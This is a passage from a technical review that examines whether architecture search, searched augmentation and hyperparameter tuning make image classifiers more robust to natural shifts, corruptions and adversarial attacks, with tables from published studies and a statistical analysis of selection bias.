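The table compares these networks with hand-designed ones. The ImageNetV2 accuracies come from Recht and colleagues, who did not test EfficientNet or MnasNet. Taori and colleagues supply the effective robustness $\rho$ on ImageNetV2, in percentage points, and the average accuracy over 38 types of image corruption.

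| Network | Clean (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | $\rho$ | Corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Searched* | | | | |
| PNASNet, large | 82.7 | 72.1 | +0.21 | 61.8 |
| NASNet, large | 82.5 | 72.2 | +0.48 | 61.7 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 82.2 | – | −0.64 | 57.2 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 80.2 | – | −0.48 | 53.3 |
| NASNet, mobile | 74.1 | 61.6 | −0.29 | 44.8 |
| MnasNet | 73.5 | – | −0.47 | 36.4 |
| *Hand-designed* | | | | |
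| SENet-154 | 81.3 | 70.5 | −0.07 | 54.1 |
| PolyNet | 80.9 | 70.3 | +0.36 | 54.0 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 80.3 | 69.6 | +0.32 | 56.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 62.2 | +0.13 | 43.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | +0.18 | 37.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3 | 61.2 | +0.12 | 40.5 |

The large versions of NASNet and PNASNet were the most accurate networks that Recht and colleagues tested, both on the original test set and on ImageNetV2. NASNet led SENet-154 by 1.2 points on the original set and by 1.7 points on ImageNetV2. The trend line relating accuracy on the two sets has a slope of about 1.1, so the lead on the original set accounts for 1.3 of those 1.7 points. The remaining 0.4 points are well within the margin of error, which is about 0.9 points either way for each network.

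Among the small networks, those found by architecture search do slightly worse than expected. NASNet mobile trails DenseNet-121 by 0.3 points on clean images and 0.6 on the new images. Recht and colleagues also tested a second published version of NASNet mobile, which scored 60.8%, so the two versions of NASNet mobile differ by more than NASNet mobile and DenseNet-121 do.

The values of $\rho$ lead to the same conclusion. Taori and colleagues list 11 networks found by architecture search and trained without extra data or special augmentation. The networks' effective robustness ranges from −0.79 to +0.48 points, and eight of the 11 are below zero. Four versions of ResNet-50, all with ordinary training on ImageNet, span a similar range, from −0.77 to +0.31. Two old hand-designed networks, Inception-v1 and BN-Inception, reach about 1.0, more than any of the 11.

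*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) found the same close relationship between clean and shifted accuracy in satellite images, wildlife photographs and several variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The relationship held across architectures, hyperparameters, training set sizes and training times. It was weaker for some corruptions in CIFAR-10-C and for the tissue images in Camelyon17. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu et al., 2024) shows that noisy data and irrelevant features can reverse the relationship.

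Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Suppose each image has a difficulty $\tau$, each network has a skill $s$, and the network classifies the image correctly with probability $\Phi(s - \tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in test set $k$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$, the network's accuracy on that set is

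$$\alpha_k = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s - \mu_k}{\sqrt{\sigma_k^2 + 1}}\right).$$

Solving for $s$ on one test set and substituting it into the formula for the other gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_2) = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + 1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2 + 1}} \, \Phi^{-1}(\alpha_1) + \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2 + 1}}.$$

This is a straight line that does not depend on $s$. If the model were right, an architecture search could only raise $s$, which moves a network along the line. A network would leave the line only if the images that are hard for it differed from those that are hard for other networks. Recht and colleagues stress that the model is an illustration and not the true explanation.

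The large NASNet beats SENet-154 by 1.2 points on clean images and by 7.6 points on corrupted ones. Between EfficientNet-B0 and B5, each extra point of clean accuracy comes with about 2.4 extra points on corrupted images. At that rate, NASNet's clean lead would account for only about three of the 7.6 points.

But the rest is probably not an effect of search. EfficientNet-B4 has nearly the same clean accuracy as NASNet but does 4.5 points worse on corrupted images. Inception-ResNet-v2, designed by hand, does 3.5 points better on them than EfficientNet-B3 at equal clean accuracy. Extending the EfficientNet slope from Inception-ResNet-v2 up to NASNet's clean accuracy gives a score of about 62% on corrupted images, almost exactly NASNet's. Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet both come from Google, so a similar training recipe might explain why they do well. At the lower end, NASNet mobile beats VGG-19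 by almost seven points, while MnasNet is four points behind ResNet-34.

### RobustART and equal training

In *RobustART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) tried to remove differences in training recipe by training 49 published architectures on ImageNet for up to 100 epochs with the same learning-rate schedule and augmentation. Transformers got a different optimiser because the usual one fails on them. They call all 49 architectures human-designed, but the list includes EfficientNet, MobileNetV3 and RegNet, which they elsewhere describe as NAS models, so the study does not cleanly separate searched from hand-designed networks.

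The five best networks on ImageNet-C were ResNeXt-101, WideResNet-101, ResNet-152, ResNet-101 and RepVGG-B3, none of which came from architecture search. Three of them were also among the five best on clean images. EfficientNet-B4 came first in one test, which measured how much accuracy varies when different software decodes and resizes the images. This matters in deployment because the finished product often uses different software from that used in training.

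Tang and colleagues conclude that, with comparable size and equal training, convolutional networks handle corrupted and natural images better than transformers. Differences in clean accuracy explain much of this gap. ResNet-50 had 76.3% clean accuracy and scored 41.4 on ImageNet-C, while the transformer ViT-B/16 had 66.7% and scored 30.0. When they trained ViT-B/16 with a recipe designed for transformers, its clean accuracy rose to 75.1% and its ImageNet-C score to 41.5, about the same as ResNet-50's. Training every network with the same recipe removes one source of bias but can introduce another if the recipe suits some architectures better.

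The study also covers 1,200 networks sampled from three supernets, one based on MobileNetV3 and two on ResNet. Tang and colleagues used half of them to study network size. In the other half, they varied input size, kernel size, depth or the expansion ratio inside the blocks, one at a time. Larger networks did better on corrupted and natural images. Changing the input or kernel size made no clear difference to results on those images, but it did affect resistance to attack.

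Larger networks usually have higher clean accuracy too, and Tang and colleagues do not correct for it, so the size effect may only reflect the usual trend of robustness rising with clean accuracy. They also sampled these networks rather than selecting them with a search, so the experiment shows which properties matter within a search space, but not whether a search would find networks above the trend.

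Their results for MobileNetV3 show how much training can improve a fixed architecture. Replacing the SGD optimiser with AdamW raised the model's ImageNet-C score from 30.2 to 36.5 and its clean accuracy from 69.2% to 73.6%.

### EfficientNet with different training

EfficientNet allows a more detailed comparison because Taori and colleagues tested the same architectures with several kinds of training. AutoAugment uses a search to choose which operations, such as rotations and colour changes, to apply to the training images, and how often and how strongly to apply them. AdvProp trains on both clean and adversarial images and normalises the two separately inside the network. The AdvProp networks in this comparison also use AutoAugment. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then average accuracy on corrupted images.

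| EfficientNet | Ordinary training (%) | AutoAugment (%) | AutoAugment and AdvProp (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 77.91 / 47.07 | 78.72 / 51.19 | 78.54 / 53.70 |
| B2 | 78.89 / 50.05 | 79.78 / 53.50 | 79.74 / 55.17 |
| B3 | 80.21 / 53.31 | 81.05 / 55.50 | 81.09 / 60.60 |
| B4 | 82.23 / 57.20 | 82.55 / 59.59 | 82.69 / 64.88 |
| B5 | 83.11 / 60.28 | 83.63 / 62.30 | 84.30 / 67.76 |

On average, AutoAugment raises accuracy by 0.7 points on clean images and 2.8 points on corrupted ones. If each point of clean accuracy brings 2.4 points of corrupted accuracy, the higher clean accuracy accounts for about 1.7 of the 2.8 points. This estimate is rough because the larger EfficientNets also take larger images, which may affect the 2.4 figure.

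AdvProp adds another 4.0 points on corrupted images but only 0.1 on clean ones, so almost none of its gain comes from clean accuracy. But it has little effect on re-collected photographs. Across B1 to B7, adding AdvProp to AutoAugment changes effective robustness on ImageNetV2 by an average of 0.14 points, and it lowers it for B1 and B2.

The architecture is the same in every row, so these gains come from training. AdvProp isn't AutoML. Someone comparing an AdvProp EfficientNet with an ordinary ResNet-50 might credit architecture search with a large robustness gain that came mostly from training on adversarial images.

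The effect of Noisy Student is harder to separate from the effect of its data. A trained network labels extra images, and a second network learns from them with noise added to make the task harder. The very large EfficientNet-L2, trained this way with 300 million extra images, reached 88.3% clean accuracy and 1.11 points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Its accuracy falls by 7.5 points there, compared with the 8.6 expected from the trend. Taori and colleagues had no EfficientNet-L2 with ordinary training for comparison, and they give no corruption score.

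Extra data could explain this result even if the architecture contributed nothing. Four hand-designed ResNeXt networks trained on a billion Instagram images have between 1.26 and 1.59 points of effective robustness. But extra data does not always help, since a ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images as EfficientNet-L2 has −0.23 points.

### Searched augmentation

AutoAugment is probably the strongest evidence that AutoML makes image models more robust when there is no attacker. It raised clean and corrupted accuracy for all five EfficientNets in the table, and raised their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 by an average of 0.45 points. Many developers would use augmentation anyway, so a searched policy, unlike adversarial training, fits into normal training.

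RandAugment simplifies the search to two settings, the number of operations per image and their strength. With EfficientNet-B5 it reached 63.35% accuracy on corrupted images, one point more than AutoAugment. With B7 it reached 69.12%, against 62.77% for AutoAugment and 68.92% for AutoAugment with AdvProp. The B7 gain over AutoAugment alone is surprisingly large, and Taori and colleagues tested only one network of each kind, so it would be worth retraining B7 a few times before relying on that gain.

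There are two reasons to be careful about the corruption results. AutoAugment chooses augmentations for their accuracy on clean images, so any gain on corrupted images is a side effect. Its operations also include changes to brightness and contrast, which are among the corruptions in ImageNet-C, so some of the gain may come from training on images similar to those in the test.

Averages can also hide large differences between corruptions. Taori and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on individual corruptions and found that this mostly helped only with the corruption used in training. Networks adversarially trained with PGD became worse at handling changes in contrast, which they say Yin and colleagues also observed in 2019. A searched policy could also improve the average while lowering accuracy on some kinds of image, so one should check performance on the corruption that matters for the application.

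Methods that don't use a search do at least as well. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of each image, reached 50.8% on corrupted images, compared with 41.6% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Its accuracy on clean images was also 1.4 points higher, which would explain about 3.4 points of the 9.2-point gain if the EfficientNet slope applies to ResNet-50. Tang and colleagues measured a smaller gain, from 41.4% to 44.3%, when they added AugMix and kept the rest of the training the same. Their score for the ordinary ResNet-50 nearly matches that of Taori and colleagues, so the scales seem comparable, and part of the larger gain may come from other differences in training.

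DeepAugment distorts training images by passing them through an image-to-image network with altered weights. Combined with AugMix, it brought ResNet-50 to 58.3% on corrupted images with slightly lower clean accuracy than usual. A ResNeXt-101 trained with the same combination makes an instructive comparison with EfficientNet-B2:

| Network | Augmentation | Clean (%) | Corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
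| ResNeXt-101 | Ordinary | 79.3 | 49.7 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | AutoAugment | 79.8 | 53.5 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | AutoAugment and AdvProp | 79.7 | 55.2 |
| ResNeXt-101 | DeepAugment and AugMix | 79.9 | 65.6 |

At equal clean accuracy, the hand-designed ResNeXt-101 with unsearched augmentation is 12 points better than the searched EfficientNet-B2 with searched augmentation. ResNeXt-101 is much larger, so the comparison ignores EfficientNet's efficiency. But with ordinary augmentation, ResNeXt-101 is worse than both EfficientNet-B2 models, so size alone cannot explain its lead.

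AutoAugment shows no clear advantage on re-collected CIFAR-10 images either. The best network that Recht and colleagues tested used it and scored 98.4% on the original images and 95.5% on the new ones. That is about 1.9 points above their fitted line,

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.69 \times \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 72.7.$$

A network trained with Cutout, which blanks out a random square in each image, is about 1.6 points above it. With only 2,000 new images, the margin of error is around one point for each network, so the difference between the two is negligible. Perhaps the straight line fits less well at very high accuracies.

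Gains on artificial corruptions do not reliably carry over to natural shifts. Among models with a robustness intervention or extra data, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.61 for still frames from videos. For the drawings and other renditions in ImageNet-R, it was 0.76 among only the models with robustness interventions other than adversarial training or extra data. Corruption scores are therefore more relevant to someone who expects drawings than to someone who expects slightly different photographs.

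Augmentation can also make models less resistant to attack. Tang and colleagues found that AugMix and Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, in most cases reduced accuracy under the worst of several attacks.

### Searches for unseen domains

The searches behind NASNet and EfficientNet did not score candidates on shifted images. In *NAS-OoD*, Bai, Ye and colleagues (2021) included such images in the search. They call their method the first architecture search for out-of-distribution generalisation, meaning good accuracy on data from a source absent from training.

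The method extends DARTS with an image generator $G$. The generator takes a training image $x$ and a label $k$ for an invented domain, and changes the image's background, texture or colour. It tries to make the supernet fail, while the search adjusts the architecture scores $\alpha$ to make it succeed:

$$\min_\alpha \max_G \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}\big(w^*(\alpha), \alpha, G(x, k)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(\alpha) = \operatorname{argmin}_w \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha, x).$$

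Without further limits, the generator could succeed by producing meaningless images, so Bai and colleagues add two penalties. One applies when the generator cannot turn an altered image back into the original, and the other when a separate classifier no longer recognises the object. The algorithm alternates single gradient steps, as DARTS does. It trains the weights $w$ on the original images and updates only the architecture scores in response to the generated ones.

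They tested the method on NICO, a collection of animal and vehicle photographs whose backgrounds and poses differ between the training, validation and test images. The table gives the average over animals and vehicles.

| Method | Accuracy on NICO (%) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 75.19 |
| Randomly drawn architectures | 78.68 |
| DARTS | 79.61 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 80.62 |
| ResNet-18 with DecAug | 82.67 |
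| SNAS | 83.00 |
| ISTA-NAS | 83.63 |
| NAS-OoD | 85.16 |

DecAug, a training method for shifted data, was the strongest method that Bai and colleagues tried with ResNet-18. SNAS and ISTA-NAS search for architectures with high ordinary accuracy. NAS-OoD beats a ResNet-18 with ordinary training by ten points, but ISTA-NAS beats it by 8.4 points without generated images. Bai and colleagues argue that ordinary searches overfit the training distribution, an explanation that fits the result for DARTS better than the results for SNAS and ISTA-NAS.

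The remaining 1.5 points depend heavily on the generator's details. When Bai and colleagues removed the requirement that the generator be able to restore the original image, accuracy fell to 83.86%, only 0.2 points above ISTA-NAS. Adding penalties from methods for shifted data to the ordinary searches lowered accuracy. ISTA-NAS fell to 80.09% with one penalty and 71.76% with another.

Their selection rule is reasonable. For the baselines, they ran five trials to choose hyperparameters, then reported test accuracy at the point in training where validation accuracy was highest. They averaged the NICO results over three runs but did not report how much the runs varied, so a lead of 1.5 points is hard to judge.

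Higher clean accuracy may explain part of the gain. In a separate test on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, NAS-OoD had 95.28% accuracy, compared with a published 93.02% for ResNet-18. Bai and colleagues don't report accuracy on NICO images from the training contexts, so we can't calculate how much of the ten-point lead on NICO exceeds the usual trend. Size does not explain the lead, because the NAS-OoD networks have only about 3 million parameters, compared with 11.7 million for ResNet-18.

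NAS-OoD also improved results on two other datasets. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and a network trains on three of these styles and is tested on the fourth. NAS-OoD averaged 84.23% accuracy, compared with 82.80% for the best other method. On an industrial dataset of fingerprints from different phone sensors, it reduced the error from 4.17% to 1.23%.

An architecture that handles one shift can do badly on another. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned architectures found on PACS to classify fingerprints, and these architectures reached about 98%, close to the 98.77% of one searched on fingerprints. The architecture found on NICO's vehicles reached 90.73%, less than ResNet-18 with ordinary training (93.05%). *NAS-OoD* suggests that large kernels and dilated convolutions help because they take in more of an object's shape, but these results give little reason to treat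 any of its designs as robust in general. *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) presents the same method and still describes the effect of architecture on such shifts as an open problem.

### Complete AutoML systems on noisy and rotated images

The searches described so far choose only an architecture or an augmentation policy. A complete AutoML system also chooses the type of model and how to prepare the data. *Testing the Robustness of AutoML Systems* covers three such systems. TPOT evolves pipelines of conventional methods such as random forests, H2O combines many models into an ensemble, and AutoKeras searches for a neural network. TPOT and H2O accept any table of numbers, and they treat the small greyscale images used in the tests as rows of pixel values.

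The main dataset was Fashion-MNIST, which has 70,000 pictures of clothing in ten classes. The researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 102 to pixel values between 0 and 255, which hides much of each picture. They tested every system after training it on clean images and again after training it on noisy ones.

| System | Clean training, clean test (%) | Clean training, noisy test (%) | Noisy training, noisy test (%) |
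|---|---|---|---|
| AutoKeras with augmentation | 94.5 | 15.9 | 85.1 |
| AutoKeras on a GPU | 92.5 | 28.3 | 81.2 |
| AutoKeras on a CPU | 91.4 | 20.5 | 81.9 |
| H2O | 90.5 | 44.9 | 82.1 |
| TPOT | 88.2 | 49.2 | 78.2 |

After clean training, the systems' accuracy ranking on noisy images was almost the reverse of their ranking on clean images, with a Spearman rank correlation of −0.9. The system with the best accuracy on clean images had the worst on noisy ones. Augmentation improved AutoKeras's accuracy on clean images but reduced it on noisy ones, probably because the augmentations used (crops, flips and blanked-out squares) do not resemble noise.

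Training on noise changes the ranking again. AutoKeras with augmentation moves from last to first, and TPOT drops from first to last. As with adversarial training, the ranking before training on the expected disturbance poorly predicts the ranking afterwards. Training on noise also reduced the accuracy of AutoKeras with augmentation on clean images from 94.5% to 74.4%.

More search time did not always help. On Fashion-MNIST, H2O sometimes had time to train only XGBoost models, which combine many decision trees. These models were more accurate at high noise levels than the large ensembles H2O built with more time, although the ensembles were slightly better on clean images. The table shows the best results from several runs with different time limits, so a typical user would probably get somewhat worse results.

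Rotation gave a different result. The choice of system hardly mattered when systems trained on upright Fashion-MNIST images were tested on images that could be turned by any angle, as all of them scored between 23% and 28%. Training on rotated images raised this to between 76% and 88%. None of these tests covers the shifts that users of tabular data often face, such as a new group of customers or records from a later year. Testing for those would require training on one group or period and testing on another.

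## Hyperparameter tuning and the effect of picking the best result

AutoML also tunes training settings, which often affect robustness more than the architecture does. This is encouraging for tuning, but it casts doubt on many architecture comparisons, because any architecture looks robust next to a hand-designed network trained with poor settings.

### Separate settings for standard and adversarial training

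Adversarial training takes so much computation that developers sometimes start with standard training and switch to attacked images later. Both phases need a learning rate, a batch size and a momentum, which sets how much of one weight update carries over into the next. In *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023) asked whether the adversarial phase should keep the standard phase's settings or use its own. They used about 50,000 GPU hours to try 19,208 configurations on three fixed architectures: a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a ResNet-18 on SVHN and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

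Separate settings cut the error on attacked images by up to 43% in some comparisons. But between the best configuration with shared settings and the best with separate ones, the reduction was only 5% on geometric average. An invented example with only the learning rate shows how both figures can be right:

| Rate, standard phase | Rate, adversarial phase | Error on attacked images (%) |
|---|---|---|
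| 0.1 | 0.1 | 70 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 40 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 42 |

After a standard phase at a rate of 0.1, keeping that rate for the adversarial phase gives 70% error. Lowering it for the adversarial phase cuts the error to 40%, a relative reduction of 43%. But someone who had to use one rate throughout would have picked 0.01 and got 42% error, so using separate rates would reduce their error by only 5% in relative terms. The 43% comes from the first kind of comparison, which starts from every possible standard phase, including ones that a tuner would reject.

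The 43% is also a maximum, whereas the 5% is an average over networks, attack sizes and lengths of the adversarial phase. The largest reduction between best configurations was still about 30%, for a ResNet-18 that faced the larger attacks and trained adversarially for only 30% of its epochs. The largest reductions came from lower learning rates and smaller batches in the adversarial phase. Mendes and colleagues suggest that the network can already classify by then and needs only small adjustments.

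These percentages are relative to the error. Five per cent of a 42% error is about two points of robust accuracy, as much as many architecture searches gain.

With two options for each of three settings, separate tuning makes the search space eight times as large. To save computation, Mendes and colleagues compared configurations after training them against weaker attacks. Errors after training with five or ten PGD steps correlated with errors after training with 20 steps at above 0.8, and usually above 0.9. FGSM was less reliable, with correlations as low as 0.53. A tuner that mixed weak and strong attacks found equally good settings up to 2.1 times as fast as the same tuner without weak attacks. Training against weak attacks looks like a better shortcut than skipping adversarial training during a search, since PGD accuracy after standard training hardly predicts PGD accuracy after adversarial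 training.

### Tuning along the trade-off with clean accuracy

Some settings of adversarial training mainly control how much clean accuracy is given up. In *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019) varied two of them, the share of attacked images in each batch and the size of the attacks. They trained a ResNet-32 on SVHN and a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and measured robust accuracy with PGD at a fixed bound.

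Robust accuracy didn't rise steadily with either setting. On SVHN it rose and fell several times, and it dropped sharply when nearly all images contained strong attacks, probably because the network was too small to learn from them. The best range of settings differed between SVHN and MNIST, so a tuner has to search again for each new dataset or network, although about 50 configurations were enough to get close to the best result.

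When Duesterwald and colleagues tuned only for robust accuracy on SVHN, the best configuration reached 40.0% accuracy under attack and 70.9% on clean images. They then required clean accuracy to be at most 14 points below the 99.3% of standard training, and the tuner found a configuration with 38.3% robust and 85.6% clean accuracy. Tuning without this limit had gained 1.7 points of robust accuracy but lost 14.7 points of clean accuracy. An architecture search that scores only robust accuracy can make the same poor trade-off, and readers can't see it if the paper reports only robust accuracy.

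### Early stopping and weight decay

Two ordinary settings have effects as large as the gains that researchers attribute to new defences. One is when to stop training. In standard training, accuracy on test images usually keeps improving or levels off. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that in adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then declines while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising.

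On CIFAR-10, a wide ResNet's accuracy under ten-step PGD was 56.8% at its best point during training and 48.6% at the end, a drop of 8.2 points. The drop was 6.6 points on SVHN and 6.7 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, with a perturbation bound of 4/255, accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

Adversarial training matches most of the methods proposed to improve on it if researchers keep the network from the best point in training. TRADES, for example, adds a term that balances clean and robust accuracy, and its published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.6% under 20-step PGD. Plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 57.7% with the same architecture and attack. The TRADES result also depended on early stopping. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy dropped to 49.4%.

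Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, is the other setting. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, are a different group from the Pang and colleagues who compared seventeen networks under one training recipe. They looked up the settings in 21 papers on adversarial training and found three values of weight decay in common use, along with training lengths from 30 to 300 epochs. Then they trained WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with each value:

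| Weight decay | Clean (%) | PGD, 10 steps (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| 0.0002 | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
| 0.0005 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |

The highest value adds 7.2 points under PGD and 5.8 under AutoAttack, while clean accuracy barely changes. These gains are in addition to those from early stopping, which these networks already used.

The effect isn't always so large. When Mok and colleagues made the same increase in weight decay, from 0.0001 to 0.0005, for seven smaller networks, the change in accuracy under PGD ranged from −1.7 to +2.7 points. Large networks may need the penalty more because they overfit more easily. In any case, no single value of weight decay allows a fair comparison of all architectures.

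### How a poorly tuned baseline creates an architecture gain

The table compares these training effects with differences between architectures from the earlier sections, all on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 8/255.

| Change | Robust accuracy gained (points) | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| *Training, same architecture* | | |
| Early stopping, wide ResNet | 8.2 | PGD |
| Weight decay 0.0005 instead of 0.0001, WideResNet-34-10 | 5.8 | AutoAttack |
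| SGD instead of the Adam optimiser, ResNet-18 | 4.5 | AutoAttack |
| Label smoothing, ResNet-18 | 0.7 | AutoAttack |
| *Architecture, same training* | | |
| ARNAS instead of DenseNet-121 | 5.2 | AutoAttack |
| RobNet-free instead of DenseNet-121 | 1.1 | AutoAttack |
| AdvRush instead of P-DARTS | 0.8 or 1.5 | AutoAttack |
| Scoring a NAS-Bench-201 search on PGD instead of clean accuracy | 0.1 to 0.3 | PGD |

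(Label smoothing trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct class.)

WideResNet-34-10 trained with the highest weight decay beats the same architecture trained with the lowest by 5.8 points under AutoAttack, which is more than ARNAS's lead over DenseNet-121. If someone presented the more robust copy as the product of an architecture search, readers would wrongly credit the gain to the architecture. Comparing the two copies at equal clean accuracy wouldn't expose the mistake, because their clean accuracies differ by only 0.2 points.

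More generally, let $r(a, h)$ be the robust accuracy of architecture $a$ with settings $h$, and let $h_a^*$ be the best settings for $a$. If a paper trains a baseline $a_0$ with settings $h_0$ and a searched network $a_1$ with settings $h_1$, the gain it reports is

$$\big[r(a_1, h_{a_1}^*) - r(a_0, h_{a_0}^*)\big] + \big[r(a_0, h_{a_0}^*) - r(a_0, h_0)\big] - \big[r(a_1, h_{a_1}^*) - r(a_1, h_1)\big].$$

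The expression in the first brackets is the real advantage of the searched architecture. The reported advantage is this plus whatever the baseline lost through poor settings, minus whatever the searched network lost in the same way. Researchers usually spend longer adjusting the training of their own network, so the errors tend to favour it. Training both networks with identical settings helps only if those settings suit both equally well.

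Some evidence suggests that the baselines in this literature could be stronger. In the comparison that used one recipe and AutoAttack, DenseNet-121 scored 47.46% and ResNet-18 scored 43.22%. Pang, Yang and colleagues got 51.58% from DenseNet-121 and 48.51% from ResNet-18, without extra data. With those scores, DenseNet-121 would have come second in the earlier table, behind ARNAS, and ResNet-18 would have matched RobNet-free and P-DARTS.

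This shows that a lead of one to three points over a published DenseNet-121 baseline could disappear with better training. It doesn't show that DenseNet-121 is better than AdvRush, because AdvRush might improve just as much with the same recipe. Weight decay probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since it gave these two networks only about one extra point in the experiment by Mok and colleagues. Early stopping could plausibly explain the rest. To find out which architecture is better, researchers would have to give both the same number of tuning trials and let each keep its own best settings.

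Tuning can also select the wrong settings if it measures robustness with a weak attack. Pang, Yang and colleagues tried a method that makes the training attacks easier by stopping them after fewer steps. On ResNet-18, it raised clean accuracy by three to four points and lowered accuracy under PGD by at most one point, so a tuner using PGD would probably have accepted it. Under the stronger AutoAttack, accuracy fell by about two points or more.

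### Choosing settings for an unseen domain

Tuning matters just as much for natural shifts. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*) compared plain training, which just minimises the average error over all the training images, with eight methods that, like NAS-OoD, aim at domains absent from training. They gave every method 20 random configurations for each test domain and the same rules for picking one. They repeated the whole study, which covered seven datasets, three times with new configurations, starting weights and data splits, training 45,900 networks in total.

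Plain training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the unseen domains. The best special method reached 67.2% and the worst 65.5%. No method beat plain training by more than one point under any of three selection rules. Plain training also beat the best earlier published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them. They suspect that a larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning explain this, and note that the competing methods might improve with the same changes.

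On PACS, one of the datasets, NAS-OoD averaged 84.23%, while a ResNet-50 with plain training reached 85.7%. The comparison isn't fair to NAS-OoD, whose networks are much smaller than a ResNet-50. But NAS-OoD's 1.4-point lead over other methods on PACS means little until the plain baseline has been tuned with the same care.

The selection rules were:

- hold back some images from every training domain, pool them, and pick the configuration that does best on them;
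- leave out each training domain in turn, and pick the configuration that does best on average on the domain left out;
- pick the configuration that does best on held-back images from the test domain itself.

The last rule, which they call an oracle, is a form of cheating, and they limited it to 20 evaluations on the test domain. It raised the average for plain training from 67.0% to 68.9%. Most of the gain came from Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from different locations, and Colored MNIST, in which the link between a digit's colour and its label changes from one domain to the next. On Colored MNIST, invariant risk minimisation rose from 51.8% to 70.2%. A much better configuration was therefore available, but testing on images from the training domains didn't identify it.

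No selection rule that uses only the available data can solve this problem. In the earlier example of cows on grass, a network that also uses the grass might be slightly more accurate on held-back photographs than one that uses only shape. The network that uses grass is the better choice if future photographs also show cows on grass, but the worse one if they show cows on beaches. The available data are the same in both cases, so the rule can't be right in both. A developer needs either some images from the new conditions or an assumption about what they will be.

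Each rule makes such an assumption. Pooling images assumes that the new domain resembles the old ones, while leaving out domains assumes that it differs from them in the way that they differ from each other. Leaving out domains did worse, with an average of 63.8% for plain training, even though its assumption sounds more suitable. Most of that drop came from Colored MNIST, which has only a few domains to learn from. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) also found that networks with high accuracy on held-back images from the training domains often did badly on the test domain, and attributed this largely to spurious correlations that the held-back images share with the training images.

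Tuning for resistance to attack has an advantage here, because a developer can attack any validation image to create examples of the expected disturbance. But this too assumes that the attacker will use similar methods.

### How much the best of many candidates owes to luck

Even when the validation data are of the right kind, the highest score in a search is usually too high. Suppose 300 networks all have a true robust accuracy of 50%, and someone tests each on 10,000 images. The standard error of each measurement is

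$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{10{,}000}} = 0.005,$$

or 0.5 points. Some networks will score a little above 50% by luck and others a little below. If their errors are independent, the best of $n$ equally good networks will on average exceed the truth by about

$$0.5 \times \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{n - 0.375}{n + 0.25}\right) \text{ points},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For 300 networks this comes to 1.4 points. The table gives the expected excess for other numbers of networks, and for a test set of 1,000 images, whose standard error is 1.6 points.

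| Candidates | Excess with 10,000 images (points) | Excess with 1,000 images (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| 300 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 5.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 6.1 |

How much a search overstates its winner's robustness depends far more on the number of images attacked than on the number of candidates. Going from 300 to 10,000 candidates adds only half a point to the overstatement, but attacking 1,000 images instead of 10,000 to save time roughly triples it.

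In practice the excess is smaller, because all the networks are tested on the same images. If the test set happens to contain many easy images, every score rises and the ranking stays the same, so the search gains only from luck specific to one network. When the networks' errors have a correlation of $c$, the excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-c}$. For instance, two independent networks with 50% accuracy would disagree on half of the images, with one right and the other wrong. If any two of the 300 networks disagree on only 12.5% of the images, the correlation is 0.75 and the excess halves, from 1.4 to 0.7 points.

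Candidates in a real search also differ in quality. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, as large as the measurement error, the highest-scoring of 300 candidates will score about two points above the average. On average, half of that gap will be real and half will be luck. So picking the highest score does tend to find a better network, but the score overstates how much better it is.

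Picking the best result also favours whichever method tries more options. Mendes and colleagues compared the best separate settings with the best shared ones, and there are eight times as many combinations of separate settings. By the formula above, that difference alone would account for only about 0.3 points of the two-point reduction. In NAS-Bench-201, however, the entire advantage of scoring on PGD is a few tenths of a point.

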